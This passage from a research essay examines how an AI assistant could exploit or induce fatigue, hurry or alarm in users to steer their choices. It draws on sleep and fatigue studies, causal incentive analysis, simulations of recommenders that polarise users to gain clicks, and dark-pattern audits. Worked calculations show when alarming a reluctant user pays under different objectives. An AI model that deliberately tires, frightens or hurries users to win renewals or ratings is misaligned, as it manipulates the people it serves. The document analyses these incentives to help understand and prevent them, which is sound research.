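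The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls. Those on the afternoon shift had been working for about 36 minutes and had taken four. Both groups received calls from the same queue, more or less at random. The tired nurses gave almost the same ratings as the fresh ones (*d* = 0.05), and their odds of choosing their usual rating were only 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses. A second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, showed small differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For every test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

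The same records would have given apparent support for decision fatigue if Andersson and colleagues had compared calls only by time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. But people who phone a nurse at midnight are probably sicker, and their local clinic is closed.

These results count against the idea that several hours of demanding work makes people noticeably careless, and Dana spent only two hours on her tax return. But the nurses were trained professionals doing familiar work, and Andersson and colleagues inferred their fatigue from the hours they had worked. The nurses' usual ratings were also their own habits, and nobody was trying to get a particular rating out of them, whereas Dana's assistant favours a particular option. Dana could still judge that option well but lack the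 energy to argue against it.

### A night without sleep

The clearest evidence on compliance comes from research on false confessions. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 students do computer tasks and repeatedly warned them not to press the Escape key, because this could destroy the study's data. About a week later, the students spent a night in the laboratory, where half slept for eight hours and staff kept the other half awake. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a summary of their time in the laboratory, which falsely stated that they had pressed the key.

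Eight of the 44 rested students signed (18%), compared with 22 of the 44 who had not slept (50%). The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high after a sleepless night, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.8. Those who refused saw the statement again and were encouraged further. After that, the total who had signed rose to 39% of the rested students and 68% of those who had not slept.

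The students had nothing to gain by signing something untrue, so they seem to have given in to another person's wishes. But if they had chosen at random between signing and refusing, about half would also have signed. Under the Boltzmann rule, a fall in β to zero would explain the first result without any added pull from the request. A fall that large seems too extreme, since all but one of the sleepless students passed a check that they were reading and understanding the materials. With only 44 people in the group, however, the true rate could be 40%, which a smaller fall in β would explain. Encouraging some of the students to refuse instead would separate the two explanations.

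Alternatively, the tired students may have come to doubt their own memories. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) gave people misleading information about something they had seen earlier, then tested what they remembered. Young adults who had missed a night's sleep were more likely to include the false details than those who had slept. The same was true of young adults and adolescents who had spent a week with only five hours a night available for sleep. The second result matters more for an assistant, because far more of its users will be short of sleep than will have been up all night. If an assistant told an exhausted Dana that she had already agreed to renew, she might well believe it.

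In the confession experiment, sleep loss raised the rate of signing most among students who had fallen for tempting wrong answers on a puzzle test. Frenda and colleagues had given them the three puzzles a week before the night in the laboratory. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who described themselves as very sleepy also had 4.5 times the odds of signing, though this partly reflects the same effect of sleep loss, since most of them had presumably been up all night. It suggests that an assistant could recognize a vulnerable moment without sensors if a user mentions that she is very tired.

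The students did not know what would happen if they signed, and Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that a suspect facing prison is in a very different position. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a review of the legal and psychological research, calls the experimental evidence preliminary and notes that interrogations lasted 16 hours on average in one collection of proven false confessions. Those cases can't show the effect of sleep loss alone, because long interrogations also involve isolation, fear and persistent questioning. A common explanation, set out in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, is that interrogation drains suspects' capacity for self-control. This assumes the same limited resource that the ego-depletion replications struggled to find. The theory isn't needed to explain an effect of sleep loss, which impairs attention,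 mood and judgement in other ways.

### Mood and alarm

Strong emotion is harder to study, partly because different emotions push people in different directions. Meier and colleagues cite research in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team had lost, and other research in which judges were less lenient on hot days. Neither made the judges more obliging. An assistant using emotion to steer someone would have to match the emotion to the request. For example, it might make Dana anxious about losing her photos, since making her irritable might well lose the sale.

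Two studies with a talking robot are unusual because they estimated decision quality directly. In both, people played a 35-round game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each round they chose one of eight gates, knowing the reward for an unguarded gate, the penalty for a guarded one and the chance of a guard. A perfectly rational player would always choose the gate with the highest expected score. The researchers fitted the Boltzmann rule to the players' choices. Their rationality parameter, λ, is the same as β. Throughout the game, the robot made either encouraging or discouraging remarks, unrelated to how well the person was playing.

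*The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (Roth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) reports pilot results from only two players. The discouraged player chose less randomly (β = 0.128) than the encouraged one, whose choices were almost random. The researchers had expected the reverse and said they could not yet draw any conclusions.

The follow-up, with 40 players, had the opposite result. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) estimated a β of 0.51 for discouraged players and 0.58 for encouraged ones, and concluded that discouragement made people less rational. The difference is small, and the paper gives no significance test for it. If one gate is worth two points more than another, a player with the lower β chooses the more valuable one 73% of the time, and a player with the higher β does so 76% of the time.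 Sixteen of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, as did 15 of the 20 encouraged ones.

Some participants played a second session in which the robot switched its tone. β rose by an average of 28% among those who went from encouragement to discouragement, although they should have got worse, and by 21% among those who switched the other way. Roth and colleagues suggest that the effect of the earlier encouragement may have lasted, but practice is a simpler explanation.

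The study also provides little evidence about arousal. Discouraged players felt less happy afterwards, but no more or less worked up than the others. Because the robot never recommended a gate, it could have made people play worse but could not have steered them. Real alarm might even sharpen attention. Roth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a threatening robot improved people's performance. But sharper attention would help Dana only if she had time to use it.

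### Hurry and distraction

Having time may matter more than being calm. The drift-diffusion model shows why hurrying people could be especially useful for steering. Suppose that the large Renew button gives renewing a head start, so that Dana needs less evidence to choose it. Her chance of renewing is then

P(B) = (exp(2v(a + z)) − 1) / (exp(4va) − 1),

where v is the rate at which evidence builds up against renewing, a is the threshold and z is the head start. With v = 1, a = 1 and z = 0.3, she renews 23% of the time, or 12% without the button.

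Suppose a deadline halves her threshold. Her renewals rise to 27% without the button and 62% with it, because the head start now covers more than half the distance to the threshold. If she is instead tired, and gathers evidence at half the rate but keeps her original threshold, she renews 27% of the time without the button and 42% with it. Hurry and fatigue can therefore impair her judgement equally, even though the button sways her more when she is hurried.

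This is only a prediction, and it depends on the button acting as a head start. If the button instead adds a little evidence at every moment, and we set its strength so that a calm Dana still renews 23% of the time, hurrying her raises this to just 35%. Nobody in the experiments with students and robots faced a deadline, so we can't tell from them which version is closer to the truth. The Swedish nurses' calls were very slightly shorter late in a shift but very slightly longer just before a break, so fatigue did not simply make them hurry.

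A distracted person may miss the flaw in a bad argument but may also miss the point of a good one, so distraction would help an assistant mainly when its reasons are poor. Twelve of Pepper's 40 opponents thought the robot was trying to distract them, and one compared it to a friend who keeps talking while you do homework. Both groups had lower β than the 0.77 that an earlier study found for people playing online. Roth and colleagues list distraction as one possible reason, along with the unfamiliar room and the fixed payment. No group played against a silent robot, so we can't tell how much the chatter contributed.

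### Ranking the states

| State | Evidence that it makes people easier to steer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of sleep | Moderate. Frenda and colleagues found a large effect on compliance in a small sample | Into the next morning at least, and probably until the person has slept |
| Many decisions in a row | Weak, and mainly for defaults. The parole data suggest an effect, but Andersson and colleagues found none in nurses | In the parole data, until a break of roughly 40 minutes to an hour |
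| Hurry | A plausible prediction, which the studies above did not test | Presumably until the deadline passes or the person stops believing in it |
| Low mood or alarm | Very weak. Roth and colleagues found a small difference in decision quality and did not measure steering | Mood was still lower just after a 35-round game |
| Distraction | Unclear, and it could help or hurt | Presumably as long as the interruption |
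| A short, tiring task | Evidence against a medium or large effect | Too doubtful to say |

The ranking of hurry, mood and distraction is a matter of judgement, and a good experiment on any of them could change it. Lack of sleep ranks first because it is the only state for which an experiment has shown people complying with a request they had good reason to refuse.

An assistant is also more likely to find a user tired than to make them tired. People stay up with a sick child or a late deadline, and an assistant only has to choose that moment to ask. It could also tire someone by keeping them talking late into the night, but that takes hours, while a countdown can create urgency in seconds. On present evidence, state exploitation therefore has a firmer psychological basis than the quicker kinds of state shaping.

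The null results are not fully reassuring, because an effect too small to matter to a hospital, such as a *d* of 0.05, could still matter to an operator with many customers. Among reluctant customers who renew 12% of the time, an effect of that size would raise the rate to about 13%. With a million such customers, the operator would gain about 10,000 renewals, and a training process with enough data could detect the difference.

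## When an assistant's objective rewards changing the user's state

If a training process scores renewals and can detect a one-point rise in them, it will reinforce whatever caused the rise. An assistant scored on the accuracy of tax returns might exhaust Dana just as badly, but doing so would not raise its score. Whether training rewards an assistant for changing the user's state therefore depends on how that state affects the score, and computer scientists have a way to work this out before training begins.

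### The path from message to reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to predict what a system will do if it pursues its objective as well as possible. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what the objective scores, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into the decision node means that the system can observe something before it chooses. For Dana's assistant, the important part of the diagram is a single line:

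message → Dana's state → Dana's choice → reward

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. Take the best message the assistant could send and keep its wording and buttons, but give Dana the state that some other message would have left her in. If the expected reward changes, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her state. In symbols, the condition is

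E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the reward and X_d is the state Dana would have been in after message d. The condition must hold for every optimal policy.

Suppose one message both shows Dana the large Renew button and alarms her, which lowers her β from 1 to 0.25. She then renews 57% of the time. If the same message left her as calm as a plain one would, she would renew 23% of the time. The other 34 percentage points, which also count toward the assistant's reward, come from the change in her state.

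Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. Every answer from the tax assistant may tire Dana, but if an accountant grades the returns, her tiredness doesn't affect the grade. If Dana grades them herself, the path exists, because tiredness may change her rating.

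The incentive isn't a defect in itself. An honest adviser relies on another path in the diagram, where the message changes what Dana believes about the plan and her beliefs then affect her choice. The diagram shows only what an assistant could gain by influencing, so someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

State exploitation requires an arrow in the other direction, from Dana's state to the assistant's decision, through signs such as slow typing. Everitt and colleagues define a *response incentive* as present when every optimal policy changes its action in response to a change in some variable. An operator could remove this incentive by hiding all signs of tiredness from the assistant. The incentive to shape her state would remain, because the path from message to reward doesn't depend on the assistant seeing how she feels; it could send everyone a countdown, for example.

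Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that might influence users' political opinions to get more clicks. They suggest, without data, that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender could gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. They acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships. The arrow from Dana's state to her choice is fairly well supported if she has missed a night's sleep, but doubtful if she has only answered forty tedious questions.

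### What the path is worth

To estimate the strength of the incentive, suppose the assistant earns one point each time Dana renews a subscription. Two of her subscriptions are about to lapse, her preferences and the assistant's push are the same for both, and the assistant has two turns. If it plainly asks her to renew one subscription in each turn, it earns 0.46 points on average. If it uses the first turn to lower her β to 0.25 and the second to ask, it earns 0.57, even though it asks about only one subscription. The assistant keeps any point it earned even if Dana recovers a minute later.

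Alarming the user in a separate message raises the assistant's score only if its objective weights a point on the next turn at least 68% as much as a point now. If the objective covers only one step, alarming the user helps only when the same message also makes the request. That combined message scores 0.57, compared with 0.23 for a plain request.

The state has to be fairly severe for a separate message to be worth a turn. If the message lowered β only to 0.5, the request that followed would earn 0.45, and the assistant would do slightly better by asking twice. A milder state can still pay if it lasts. Over three turns, one such message and two requests earn 0.90, while three plain requests earn 0.69. In general, if a state lasts for n requests, creating it pays when

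n × (P′ − P) > P,

where P is the chance of a renewal without the state and P′ is the chance with it. The left side is what the assistant gains from the altered requests, and the right side is the plain request it gave up.

This result assumes that Dana is reluctant. If she wanted both subscriptions, two plain requests would earn the assistant 1.89, while alarming her first would earn 0.79. An assistant that couldn't tell reluctant users from willing ones would earn more by sending a separate alarming message only if more than about 91% of its users were reluctant. The threshold is about 31% for a single message that both alarms and asks.

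### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a causal influence diagram for their recommender, with a hidden variable for the user's interests that its record of clicks doesn't capture. Recommendations affect these interests, which affect later clicks and so the reward. This path concerns Kasirzadeh and Evans because it gives the recommender an incentive to change the user. They don't object to paths that run only through the record, because designers want the system to seek out recommendations that users welcome.

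Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering". They argue that it differs from *reward-function tampering*, even though the user's reactions determine what the system earns. In reward-function tampering, a system interferes with the rule that turns outcomes into points. Dana's assistant would be doing this if it changed its own settings so that a cancellation counted as a renewal. When it alarms her instead, it changes the probability that she renews after a given message, which is part of the transition function. The rule stays the same and every renewal is real, so an auditor who checked the assistant's points against Dana's account would find nothing wrong.

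The difference also affects which remedies can work. Several proposed solutions to reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it needs a person's clicks to reveal something about their interests in order to make useful recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the system the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. To apply the second definition to Dana's assistant, one could train a second assistant the same way on simulated customers whose β never changes. If the real assistant sends countdowns and the second one doesn't, the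 real one has learned to use its effect on people.

The second definition is more useful because it concerns behaviour, but it also covers kind behaviour. For example, an assistant that had learned to tell tired customers to sleep on a decision would differ from the assistant it is compared with. Two training runs can also produce different policies by chance, so the comparison works best with an algorithm that reliably learns the same policy.

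Kasirzadeh and Evans used such an algorithm in a simulation. Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. It keeps count of how many articles from each source it has offered and how many the user has clicked. There are five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
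|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The simulation includes one way of changing users. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change.

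The researchers trained the recommender with *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and gradually corrects the estimates. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly offered centrist and left-wing articles and inferred the user's type from the clicks. In the second quarter, it mainly offered right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it offered mostly left-wing articles, which the polarised users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, it followed their existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not included in training.

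The middle phase can increase total clicks. By a rough calculation, showing a strong left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If those eight articles raised the user's chance of clicking to the ceiling, fifteen left-wing articles afterwards would get about 5.3 extra clicks.

However, a much cruder policy earned a similar reward. It picked the first ten articles at random, then always chose the source with the best record so far, so it polarised people only by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a safer one did about as well. But the comparison also suggests that an operator in this simulated world would lose little by forbidding deliberate polarisation.

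The researchers assumed the polarising effect, basing it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, and they describe their version as greatly simplified. The result is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use such an effect where one exists, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people. A version for Dana's assistant would need an assumption about how β responds to messages, and the evidence for that is even weaker than the evidence for the polarising effect.

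### When the user's own judgement is the reward

Dana's assistant earns a commission that doesn't depend on what she thinks of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why rewarding the assistant for pleasing her instead may not solve the problem. The paper extends the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so Dana can score the same message differently when she is calm than when she is alarmed. The system's actions can also change θ.

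Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers, of which these three are the simplest:

- *Real-time reward* scores each action by the person's judgement at that moment.
- *Final reward* scores the whole interaction by the person's judgement at the end.
- *Initial reward* scores the whole interaction by the person's judgement at the start.

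Real-time reward, which scores each action by what the user wants at that moment, gives the system a reason to change the user into someone who will score it more highly. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob doesn't want it, and each later one scores 100 because by then he does. Over three or more steps, the best policy is always to convert him. Similarly, Dana's assistant might lose a little goodwill when it alarms her, then earn high ratings once she is anxious and grateful for every reminder.

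Final reward creates an even stronger incentive of this kind, because it doesn't depend on what the person thought beforehand. If Dana rates the conversation just after renewing, she may rate it highly out of relief about her photos, even though the assistant caused the fright. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge a response after reading it.

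Initial reward removes the direct benefit of changing how the user judges outcomes, but it can preserve a bad starting point. If the assistant learned what Dana wanted while she was panicking, it would keep acting on those wants after she had calmed down. The objective can also favour changing people. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximised his initial judgement would push him into poetry and keep him there.

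It is hard to say which of Bob's judgements should prevail without favouring one of his two conflicting sets of preferences. Dana's case is easier if tiredness only makes her choices follow the same preferences less closely. Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable that temporary influences such as hunger or strong emotion should generally not count as changes in what a person wants. They add that current methods of learning from people don't separate these influences from changes in preferences.

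### Longer horizons and passing states

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the system can move them irreversibly from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. Any loss of reward from making the change is fixed, while the gain from the higher average keeps growing with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss.

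The theorem assumes that the person can't return to their original state. That may be realistic for Bob, but tired people sleep and frightened people calm down. When the state is temporary, the assistant has to incur the loss again each time it wants the benefit. The rule given earlier, n × (P′ − P) > P, depends on how long the state lasts but not on the length of the horizon. If a mild fright lasts for only one request and doesn't produce a net gain over two turns, repeating it won't produce one over two thousand.

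Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has a model that covers the ground between permanent and passing changes. Its changing variable is reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser's suggestions. Each round, the adviser either gives its most helpful answer or sends a message that builds reliance, which closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to complete reliance. Reliance also decays by a fraction δ per round. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance at a rate α, and a message that builds reliance costs c in approval straight away. Building reliance can pay only if the discount factor is above

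c / (α × η + c × (1 − δ)).

In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1 and η is 0.01. If reliance never decays, the threshold is about 0.91. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 then gains by building reliance in 16-round conversations, but not in 15-round ones.

By the same formula, if reliance fades by 5% per round, the threshold rises to just over 0.95 and this adviser no longer has a reason to build reliance. If it fades by 10% or more, no discount factor below one is high enough. Oberman's reliance is a habit that might last for months, like following a navigation app until one can no longer find the way alone. Alarm probably fades much faster, so a message that causes it must have a large effect soon to be worthwhile. An assistant with a long horizon therefore has more reason to cultivate Dana's trust than to keep her frightened.

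However, no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A shorter horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and leaves less time to make up any reward lost in influencing users, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it can also hide the long-term downsides of influence from the system. In their clickbait example, users later lose trust in the recommendations, but a system that looks only one step ahead never takes this into account.

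The same trade-off applies to a message that alarms Dana and asks her to renew. Suppose each such message has a one-in-ten chance of making her mute the assistant for good, and that she otherwise calms down before the next request. The assistant then earns most by asking plainly if ten or more requests remain, and by alarming her every time if nine or fewer remain. A longer horizon therefore protects Dana only while the assistant expects to make many more requests, and gives her little protection if she is about to close her account.

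### Objectives that reward clearer thinking

The path from message to reward does not determine which state the assistant should prefer. Suppose its score is Dana's utility, which is 2 points if she lets the plan lapse and 0 if she renews. Without a push, the assistant averages 1.76 points at β = 1 and 1.24 at β = 0.25. It also has an instrumental control incentive on her state, but it gains by making her more deliberate.

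Under the Boltzmann rule, raising β never lowers the person's expected utility, whatever the options. When β rises slightly, expected utility rises at a rate equal to the variance of the utility of their choices, and a variance can't be negative. The gain is zero only if every option the person might choose is equally good. The result also holds with a push that acts outside deliberation.

The best timing for the assistant also depends on how much it discounts future points. If it finds Dana exhausted at midnight, it can present the choice now and score 1.24, or suggest that she sleep on it and score 1.76 in the morning. Waiting is better for the assistant if it values a point tomorrow at more than 71% of a point today and the plan doesn't expire overnight.

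*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an objective that doesn't require the system to know what people want. The objective rewards the system for people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. To measure a person's power, one estimates the probability that they would achieve each goal if they had it, raises each probability to an exponent (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), adds the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Heitzig and Potham note that if β depends on the person's state, the system has an incentive to choose states with a higher β.

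We can see this by applying their formula to Dana's two options, leaving out the push and the delay. If she could always get the outcome she wanted, her power would be one bit. At β = 1, she gets the outcome she wants 88% of the time and her power is 0.63 bits. At β = 0.25, she gets it 62% of the time and her power is −0.37 bits. The assistant therefore loses one bit by tiring her, whether or not she wants the plan.

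The objective also rewards adapting to a person's limits. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a system offers a person a menu in which each item achieves a different goal. The best menu length is about e^β − 1, so the system should offer around 19 items to someone with β = 3 but only 6 to someone with β = 2. If a system can't improve a tired user's state, it can still make the choice easier by offering fewer items.

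### An assistant that thinks it knows better

Suppose Dana prefers to let the plan lapse, but a caring assistant is convinced that she will bitterly regret losing her photos and that renewing is worth 2 units to her. If it scores itself on its own view of her interests, it has the same incentives as the assistant that works on commission. The table gives the average score for one choice, without a push.

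| What the assistant scores | Dana at β = 1 | Dana at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One point per renewal | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Dana's utility by her own preferences | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Dana's utility as the assistant sees it | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Carroll and colleagues discuss this kind of objective as *privileged reward*, which evaluates everything with a single reward function that someone has chosen as correct. They see nothing wrong with it if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but doubt that anyone can identify such a function in complex settings. If a mistake in either direction would harm Dana equally, the assistant gains by muddling her as soon as it thinks she is more likely wrong than right, so it doesn't need to be very confident.

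The assistant could also explain its reasons. If a good explanation would change a rested Dana's preference from 2 units against renewing to 2 units in favour, she would renew 88% of the time. Explaining makes her more likely to renew than muddling her does if it has more than about a one in three chance of convincing her. The exception therefore matters mostly for people who have heard the reasons and still refuse.

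But an informed refusal is evidence that the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant starts out 80% sure that renewing is better for Dana, and that she knows her own interests when well informed. If she hears the reasons while rested and still declines, its confidence should fall to 35%. If she declines while exhausted, it should fall only to 71%, because a tired person's refusal carries less information. By lowering her β, the assistant would weaken the best evidence that could correct it. It would have to start out more than 88% sure to still think renewing is probably better for her after she declines while rested.

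This argument fails for people who can't judge their own interests even when rested and informed, such as someone with severe delusions. It also fails when there is no time to think, but an urgent warning about a real danger is usually accurate anyway. Philosophers who would defer to an idealised version of a person also offer little support for making people think less clearly. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of the ideal observer that requires someone "in a calm frame of mind".

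Objectives that favour clear thinking can have a related weakness. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise that a system with their objective might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make everyone less able to achieve their goals. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours in a drought that the other has already cut back on water. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this would be undesirable. If their hypothesis is correct, an assistant could keep people rested and unhurried and still deceive them for their own good.

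### From incentive to behaviour

Training may not find the policy that an incentive favours. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. They avoided deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that industry favours, because it might have settled on a good, safe policy even when tampering would have earned more reward. Their simulation therefore shows which policy the objective favours, but gives little evidence of how often commercial training would find it.

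A larger advantage is easier for training to find. An experimenter would need about 380 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an average of 0.57 points from one of 0.46 at the usual 5% significance level. Training isn't a significance test, but it has to extract the same signal from the same noise. If the untrained assistant sends an alarming message before a request in one conversation out of a thousand, it will take around 380,000 conversations to produce that many examples. For a single message that both alarms the user and makes the request, the experimenter would need only about 30 conversations of each kind, because the advantage is three times as large. Training should probably discover such messages well before longer plans, though a company with millions of users could quickly collect enough conversations for either.

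An assistant can also change people's states without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to a person under a policy with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If every optimal policy changes what happens to the person, they count this as an incentive for influence, so a tax assistant whose best answers always tire Dana could qualify. Everitt and colleagues would call her tiredness a side effect, because it does not increase the assistant's reward.

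## Interface designs that hurry, tire or alarm people, and the law on them

For years, companies have used *A/B tests* to look for profitable ways to influence website visitors, without any reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that sells more.

Some dark patterns seem likely to make people less deliberate. Countdown timers and low-stock warnings may hurry people, while repeated requests and long cancellation procedures may tire them. A button that reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" may embarrass them into accepting, and a frightening message may alarm them. Other dark patterns, such as fees that appear only at checkout, hide information from people who may be thinking clearly.

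### False deadlines on shopping sites

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping sites, added products to the cart and went to the checkout. They grouped similar pieces of text from these pages, searched the groups for dark patterns and found at least one on 1,254 sites, or about 11%. The program read only text and sampled only some products, so the true share was higher. The table shows the patterns that might change a shopper's state.

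| State | Design | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | Low-stock message | 581 |
| Hurry | Countdown timer | 361 |
| Hurry | "Sale ends soon", with no date | 84 |
| Hurry | High-demand message | 43 |
| Emotion | Wording that shames people for declining | 164 |
| Fatigue | Subscription that is hard to cancel | 31 |

The program returned to the sites every four hours for five days to check which deadlines were real. Of the 393 timers, 157 (40%) were false: either the timer restarted with the same offer, or the offer continued after the timer ran out.

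Mathur and colleagues could show that 17 of the 632 low-stock messages were false. Sixteen of the 17 sites lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and the other picked it at random. Many of the remaining messages may have been true, but the researchers examined only sites where the stated stock had changed between visits, so they would have missed a shop that always claimed to have three left.

Shops can get these designs from outside suppliers. Mathur and colleagues found 22 companies that supplied other sites with pop-ups about what other customers were buying, and many of these companies also offered urgency or scarcity messages. One supplier invited shops to exploit customers' fear of missing out. Another had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" that explained how to display fake orders.

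### What timers and emotional appeals do to choices

A design's popularity among shops doesn't prove that it works. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a data protection and identity theft plan through one of three sets of screens. The first let people accept or decline, and 11% accepted. The second, a mild dark pattern, recommended accepting and made declining take extra steps, and 26% accepted. The third, an aggressive version, added screens of information about identity theft and made people wait before they could move on, and 42% accepted.

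Some people quit the experiment partway through. Counting them as refusals lowers the acceptance rates to 25% for the mild design and 37% for the aggressive one, according to Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). This implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group quit. An operator using such an aggressive design would gain sales but also permanently lose some customers.

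The aggressive version combined effort, delay and fear, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately in a second experiment. Making it laborious to decline was among the most effective designs, while messages telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups.

Three marketing researchers, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith, also had trouble getting countdown clocks to work. Lamberton describes their experiments in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*. They varied the product and the size of the discount, but adding a clock to an offer never made people more likely to buy or willing to pay more. When offered 30% off pizza for today only, some people wondered whether the restaurant's ingredients were about to expire. A sale tied to Christmas did slightly better than one with an arbitrary deadline,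 but only on the last day. Lamberton thinks that online shoppers recognise the pressure and resent it. People might be less suspicious of an assistant that mentions a deadline while helping them with something else, but these experiments didn't test that.

There is better evidence that scarcity messages increase buying. *A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023), a Brazilian legal study, reports experiments by Sin and colleagues in which messages about limited quantity and high demand led to more impulse buying than a page without them. Unlike a timer, these messages also imply that other people want the product, so they may work partly by making it seem more desirable and less by hurrying the buyer.

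These experiments measured what people bought, but to find out whether people decided badly, researchers also need to know what they wanted. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues asked 7,430 people in six EU countries how much they would pay to keep their data private. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages that differed only in privacy and price. The cheaper one sold the buyer's data, and the discount was always €2.50 less than the person had said their privacy was worth. Choosing the cheaper package therefore contradicted their own valuation, and participants earned more if they chose the other one.

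The researchers also made some participants wait before choosing and paid others to choose quickly. With a plain design, 38% of those who waited chose inconsistently, compared with 45% of those who hurried. This is direct evidence that hurry lowers decision quality, which the experiments with sleepless students and talking robots could not provide.

It is less clear that hurry also makes people easier to steer. Bogliacino and colleagues tested three designs that favoured the cheaper package. One hid the privacy terms, one used an emotional message, and one matched a picture to the person's personality. On average, the designs raised inconsistent choices by 9 percentage points, to 47%, among people who waited, but by only about 6 points, to 51%, among those in a hurry.

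By the Boltzmann rule described earlier, hurry reduced β to about 41% of its usual value. The rule then predicts that 54% of the hurried people would choose inconsistently if the designs acted outside deliberation, and 49% if β scaled the designs' influence too. The actual figure was 51%, too close to both predictions to choose between them confidently, especially since hiding the terms isn't a push in the sense used here. Either way, the site's operator would gain from combining hurry with a dark pattern, because together they raised inconsistent choices from 38% to 51%.

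In a second study, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned people values for each feature and paid them according to their choices. The design used emotionally charged words, highlighted features and a coloured button to promote one package. Mistakes rose by 18 percentage points from a baseline of 36% when it promoted the worse package, and fell by 15 points when it promoted the better one. If the emotional wording had mainly made people careless, both versions should have increased mistakes, so it seems instead to have pushed people towards the promoted package. Running both versions on hurried and unhurried people would be the reversed-push test proposed earlier.

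### Repeated requests and approvals

Declining one offer takes little effort, but an interface can present many. *Deception by Design* (2026) audits a McDonald's ordering kiosk by following a simulated customer who is in a hurry because other people are waiting. Over twelve screens, the kiosk presents preselected options, extra steps and offers of additional items, then, near the end, prompts about cancelling and a request for a donation. The hurry comes from the queue rather than the kiosk, so the design would be state exploitation if it works. The audit doesn't test whether real customers buy more.

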